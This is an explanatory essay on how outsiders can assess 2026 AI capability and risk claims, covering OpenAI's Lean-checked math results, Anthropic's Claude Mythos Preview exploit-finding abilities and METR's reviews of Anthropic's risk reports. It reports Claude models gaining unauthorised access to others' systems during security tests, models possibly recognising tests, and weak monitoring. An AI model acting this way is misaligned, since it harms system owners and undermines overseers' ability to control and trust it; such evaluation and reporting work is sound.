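The evidence that a result is correct is strongest when the Lean code states the paper's main theorem and other people have run it. The quasi-Riemann result meets this standard. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's shared library, and Leech and colleagues link to a check repeated outside OpenAI. Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which came from a competitor, confirmed the conclusion but didn't test OpenAI's argument. If all the nontrivial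 zeros have real part ½, none can have a real part above 7/8.

Many other results have much less support. One paper proves that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new papers from the same release, so a mistake in either could invalidate it, much as the sign error affected three papers. On 12 November Buzzard still knew of only three withdrawals, all of papers without Lean code. He had no reason to expect the remaining Lean code to fail his tests, but nobody had yet run them for many of the papers. The number of withdrawals, three out of 722, may be low partly because people had read so few of the papers closely.

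An outsider has to ask people who know the earlier work whether a result is new. For the famous problems, their answers are good evidence. Moshkovitz would have known if someone had already proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and Xiaolei Wu had tried many times to settle one of the group theory problems with ChatGPT. The less famous a problem is, the more likely it is to have an earlier solution that has been forgotten, as happened with the Erdős problems.

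A new result can also use old ideas. Roman Sauer was stunned to find a technique from his own work in the solutions to two very different problems. He and Sabine Braun had used it in a paper that Hannah Alpert later extended. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". His testimony supports OpenAI's claim to new theorems and also shows that the model built on published ideas. Poor citations make it hard for anyone but the original author to trace where such ideas came from.

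The importance of the problems is mostly for specialists to judge, and their first reactions are useful even though they hadn't checked the proofs. Wu saw almost all the major open problems of his field on the list. Wilton named three that he cared about a lot and mentioned at least ten more. He was attacking the release, so he had reason to call the problems trivial if he thought they were. Wu met people who said the solved problems in their own fields weren't so important, but he seems to have seen this as a stage in accepting the news.

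Leech and colleagues also report that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics. AI models compiled that ranking, so it is weaker evidence than the opinion of someone who has spent years on one of the problems. About 27% of the time, the model had solved only special cases of the named problem, so the name can mislead too. The Straits Times' summary makes clear that the release solved none of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, though TechSpot reported advances related to three of them. Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for any of the results, but he expects some to follow if people come to understand the ideas.

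Outsiders depended almost entirely on OpenAI for the claim that AI worked alone, and Lean can't show how much humans helped. A single prompt can be one sentence stating the problem or several pages of expert advice about which approach to try. Only ten prompts were published, so a reader can't tell which kind was usual. For the August results, OpenAI had stated that humans used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, which is a different kind of help from supplying an idea.

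The release gives the least support to the last claim, that the results are typical. Even by OpenAI's count, the model produced no reportable result for more than nine out of ten problems. The most celebrated result came from outside the standard procedure, so the three-hour average does not apply to it. Leech and colleagues classify 21% of the results as counterexamples, so at least the successes were not mostly lucky searches for an object that breaks a rule.

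A fixed list of problems chosen by someone else gives a better idea of typical performance. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures in the official run, and OpenAI's October release included solutions to more than two. The internal model was therefore probably much stronger, but nobody outside the company could run it under the same limits. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the model. People who can use it will be able to choose their own problems and count the failures.

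## Claude Mythos Preview: claims about a model the public could not use

When OpenAI released its mathematical results in October 2026, it kept the model private but published the proofs so that others could check them. Six months earlier, Anthropic had announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld both the model and much of the evidence from the public. The company thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release would help criminals. Publishing every flaw the model had found would also have shown them where to attack. Outsiders had to rely on a few published examples and on reports from people with access.

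### What Anthropic claimed and what it withheld

In its announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed a leap in the ability to find flaws (mistakes in a program that could be dangerous) and exploit them (turn them into working attacks). It wrote that Mythos Preview had, within a few weeks, found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at this work, and that Mythos Preview had nearly always done it without human guidance.

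The announcement describes three discoveries, all of them software flaws that developers had already fixed. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a set of flaws in Linux that together let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Specialists could examine all three and confirm they were real.

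Anthropic withheld the model from the public, along with the details of flaws that developers hadn't fixed yet. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations could use the model to secure their own software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. The announcement doesn't include the number of suspected flaws that turned out to be false alarms, so the total of "thousands" was hard to interpret.

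### How a company can commit to a secret

For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details and promised to reveal the details once the flaw was fixed. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, but the slightest change to the file produces a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, "hello" gives 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives 64 beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to recover a file from its hash without guessing the file.

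Suppose that on 7 April a company writes a file describing a software flaw and publishes only the file's hash. In June, after the developers have fixed the flaw, the company publishes the file. Anyone can then hash the file and compare the result with the April hash. If the two match, the company had that exact description in April, rather than writing it later, after someone else had found the flaw. This check requires a dated copy of the April hash that the company can't alter, such as one in a public web archive.

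A hash hides a short description poorly. If the file contained one of a million likely sentences, an attacker could hash them all in about a second and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the file before hashing it, and to reveal that string with the rest of the file.

A matching hash shows when the description existed, but not whether the flaw is serious. Other experts have to judge that once they can read about it. The match also doesn't show whether the model or a person found the flaw, how much the search cost, or whether an older model could have found it. A company could commit to a hundred suspected flaws and later reveal only the thirty that turned out to be real. Outsiders can guard against this by counting the hashes the company never explains.

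### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, could run the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so success is easy to check. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

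These tasks each test one skill, so AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever done so. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the average number of steps completed is a better basis for comparison. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

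The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower.

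### A clear advance in exploiting flaws

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought together the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index and drew a straight line through the scores of models released since early 2025. If the line is $a+bt$, with the date $t$ in months, a model released at $t_0$ with a score of $S$ is ahead of the trend by

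$$\frac{S-a}{b}-t_0$$

months. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April. On other tests, both models scored close to the maximum. AISI's first results probably also came from the early version, because Epoch AI reports that the April version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

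Harder benchmarks appeared within weeks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two of them. ExploitBench, made by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control on 21 of them. No other model did so in the standard set-up, although one reached it on two flaws with private software. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, and Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

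Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks. For ExploitBench, a program scored the attempts, and the benchmark's makers checked the results and transcripts that Anthropic sent them. They had to trust that Anthropic had sent everything, but the gap between 21 and zero is too large for a little selective reporting to explain. ExploitGym's tasks had some standard defences switched off, so its results are weaker evidence about attacks on fully protected software.

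### A less certain advance in finding them

No public benchmark was hard enough to measure how well the best models find flaws, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had recorded. The number was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic's partners had also started spending far more on looking for flaws. If each flaw costs as much to find as before, tripling the budget triples the number found, even if the model is no better. A fair comparison would give an older model the same code and budget.

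Reports from organisations with access were mostly favourable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but those models included OpenAI's. Amazon's cloud division found further improvements to make in some of its most thoroughly tested code. Amazon and Palo Alto Networks have some commercial interest in such reports, because Amazon sells access to Claude and security companies gain customers when people worry about attacks.

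The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were much less impressed. Other AI tools had already searched their code, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. A start-up called AISLE claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE chose its examples after Anthropic had published them, and recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

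Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been good at it too. Its practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges more accurately how serious a flaw is. This could still matter a great deal, since people have to investigate every alarm.

### The sceptics, and what the wider release settled

In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who did not doubt some of the results but complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model, and that the test conditions and what people had contributed were unclear. These complaints were reasonable in April. AISI's tests and the new benchmarks have since resolved much of them for exploitation, but readers still depend largely on Anthropic's account of how much of the work the model did in finding the thousands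 of flaws.

Another objection was that the model only continued an existing trend. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, saw no break in the trend after allowing for the model's larger size and the time since earlier models. This explains the jump more than it denies it, and he agreed that the model's hacking abilities justified restricting it. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, replied to critics who had found his video about the model alarmist, and gave them a 50% chance of being right.

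Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models of this strength would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic released one itself on 9 June. Its announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Fable 5 as a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave a narrower group access to Mythos 5, which is modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity. In August, it added Mythos 5 to a security product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026), and since October qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access.

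The public received the model with safeguards, so its quick release doesn't show what would have happened without them, or that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. More persuasive evidence of Mythos Preview's ability came in July, when HAWK's designers confirmed the model's attack on their signature scheme, though analysing such a scheme is a different skill from searching software for bugs.

### Why a company might call its own model dangerous

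Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. Anthropic planned to charge its partners for Mythos Preview once their free use ran out, and it told governments in the announcement that the United States needed to keep its lead in AI. Restricting access kept out most of the people who might have shown the model was less impressive than Anthropic claimed.

The claim also had disadvantages for Anthropic, which gave up sales to everyone else and strengthened the case for regulating its products. Anthropic also gave the model to competitors such as Google, whose engineers would have noticed if it couldn't find anything. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing to restrict a similar model, which suggests that the concern wasn't only Anthropic's, although OpenAI could benefit from the same publicity. Because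 Anthropic had reasons both to make the claim and to avoid making it, the warning itself is weak evidence of danger.

Anthropic's interests are simpler when it rates the risk from its own models, because it has an obvious reason to prefer a low rating. Much of the evidence is also inside the company.

### What METR saw in the private risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argues that its models probably aren't very good at doing harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. One limitation it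 lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, read the internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on that document. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They might therefore not agree about a more capable model, even if Anthropic's safety work stayed just as good.

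Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This limits what their agreement is worth. Suppose a review like theirs would endorse a low rating 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is higher. The endorsement would then multiply the odds of low risk by only 1.5. (These percentages are invented.)

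The private version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this, and it reflected badly on Anthropic, which had given METR access.

Preparing for a reviewer can also uncover problems. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff who were assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as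 serious.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of a different risk, that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The table shows how METR's access and verdicts varied. The first row comes from METR (2026) and the last from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| Review | What METR could see | Verdict |
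|---|---|---|
| May, on automated research | the February report and some other private material | the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" |
| 20 October, on misalignment | the internal August report | risk probably low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| 5 November, on automated research | the internal August report and extensive other private data | risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

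### Whether METR is independent enough

METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its reviews, but it does accept free use of their models for research. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this access is worth a great deal of money and that METR also lacks independence in other ways. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, paid for that programme. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof.

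METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Anthropic has compared its reviewers to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but the comparison is misleading because those inspectors have legal powers and a bank can't send them away.

The ties are less worrying because METR has not always agreed with Anthropic. It rejected the reasoning in the February report and disagreed about the warning threshold in November. Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but METR can tell the public things that Anthropic would not have volunteered.

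The terms have improved since Gyges wrote in September. METR agreed to do the October review under older terms, which let Anthropic block publication or remove any part of the text, though Anthropic did neither. Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six members, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic can no longer block publication, but it can remove certain kinds of information, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

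Anthropic used this power heavily in November. METR was free to state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers progress faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

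That makes the reviewers' judgement especially important and especially hard for anyone else to assess. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that researchers can't develop safety standards if they can't see the basis for the judgements they have to rely on. By contrast, an auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants already agree on how to do it.
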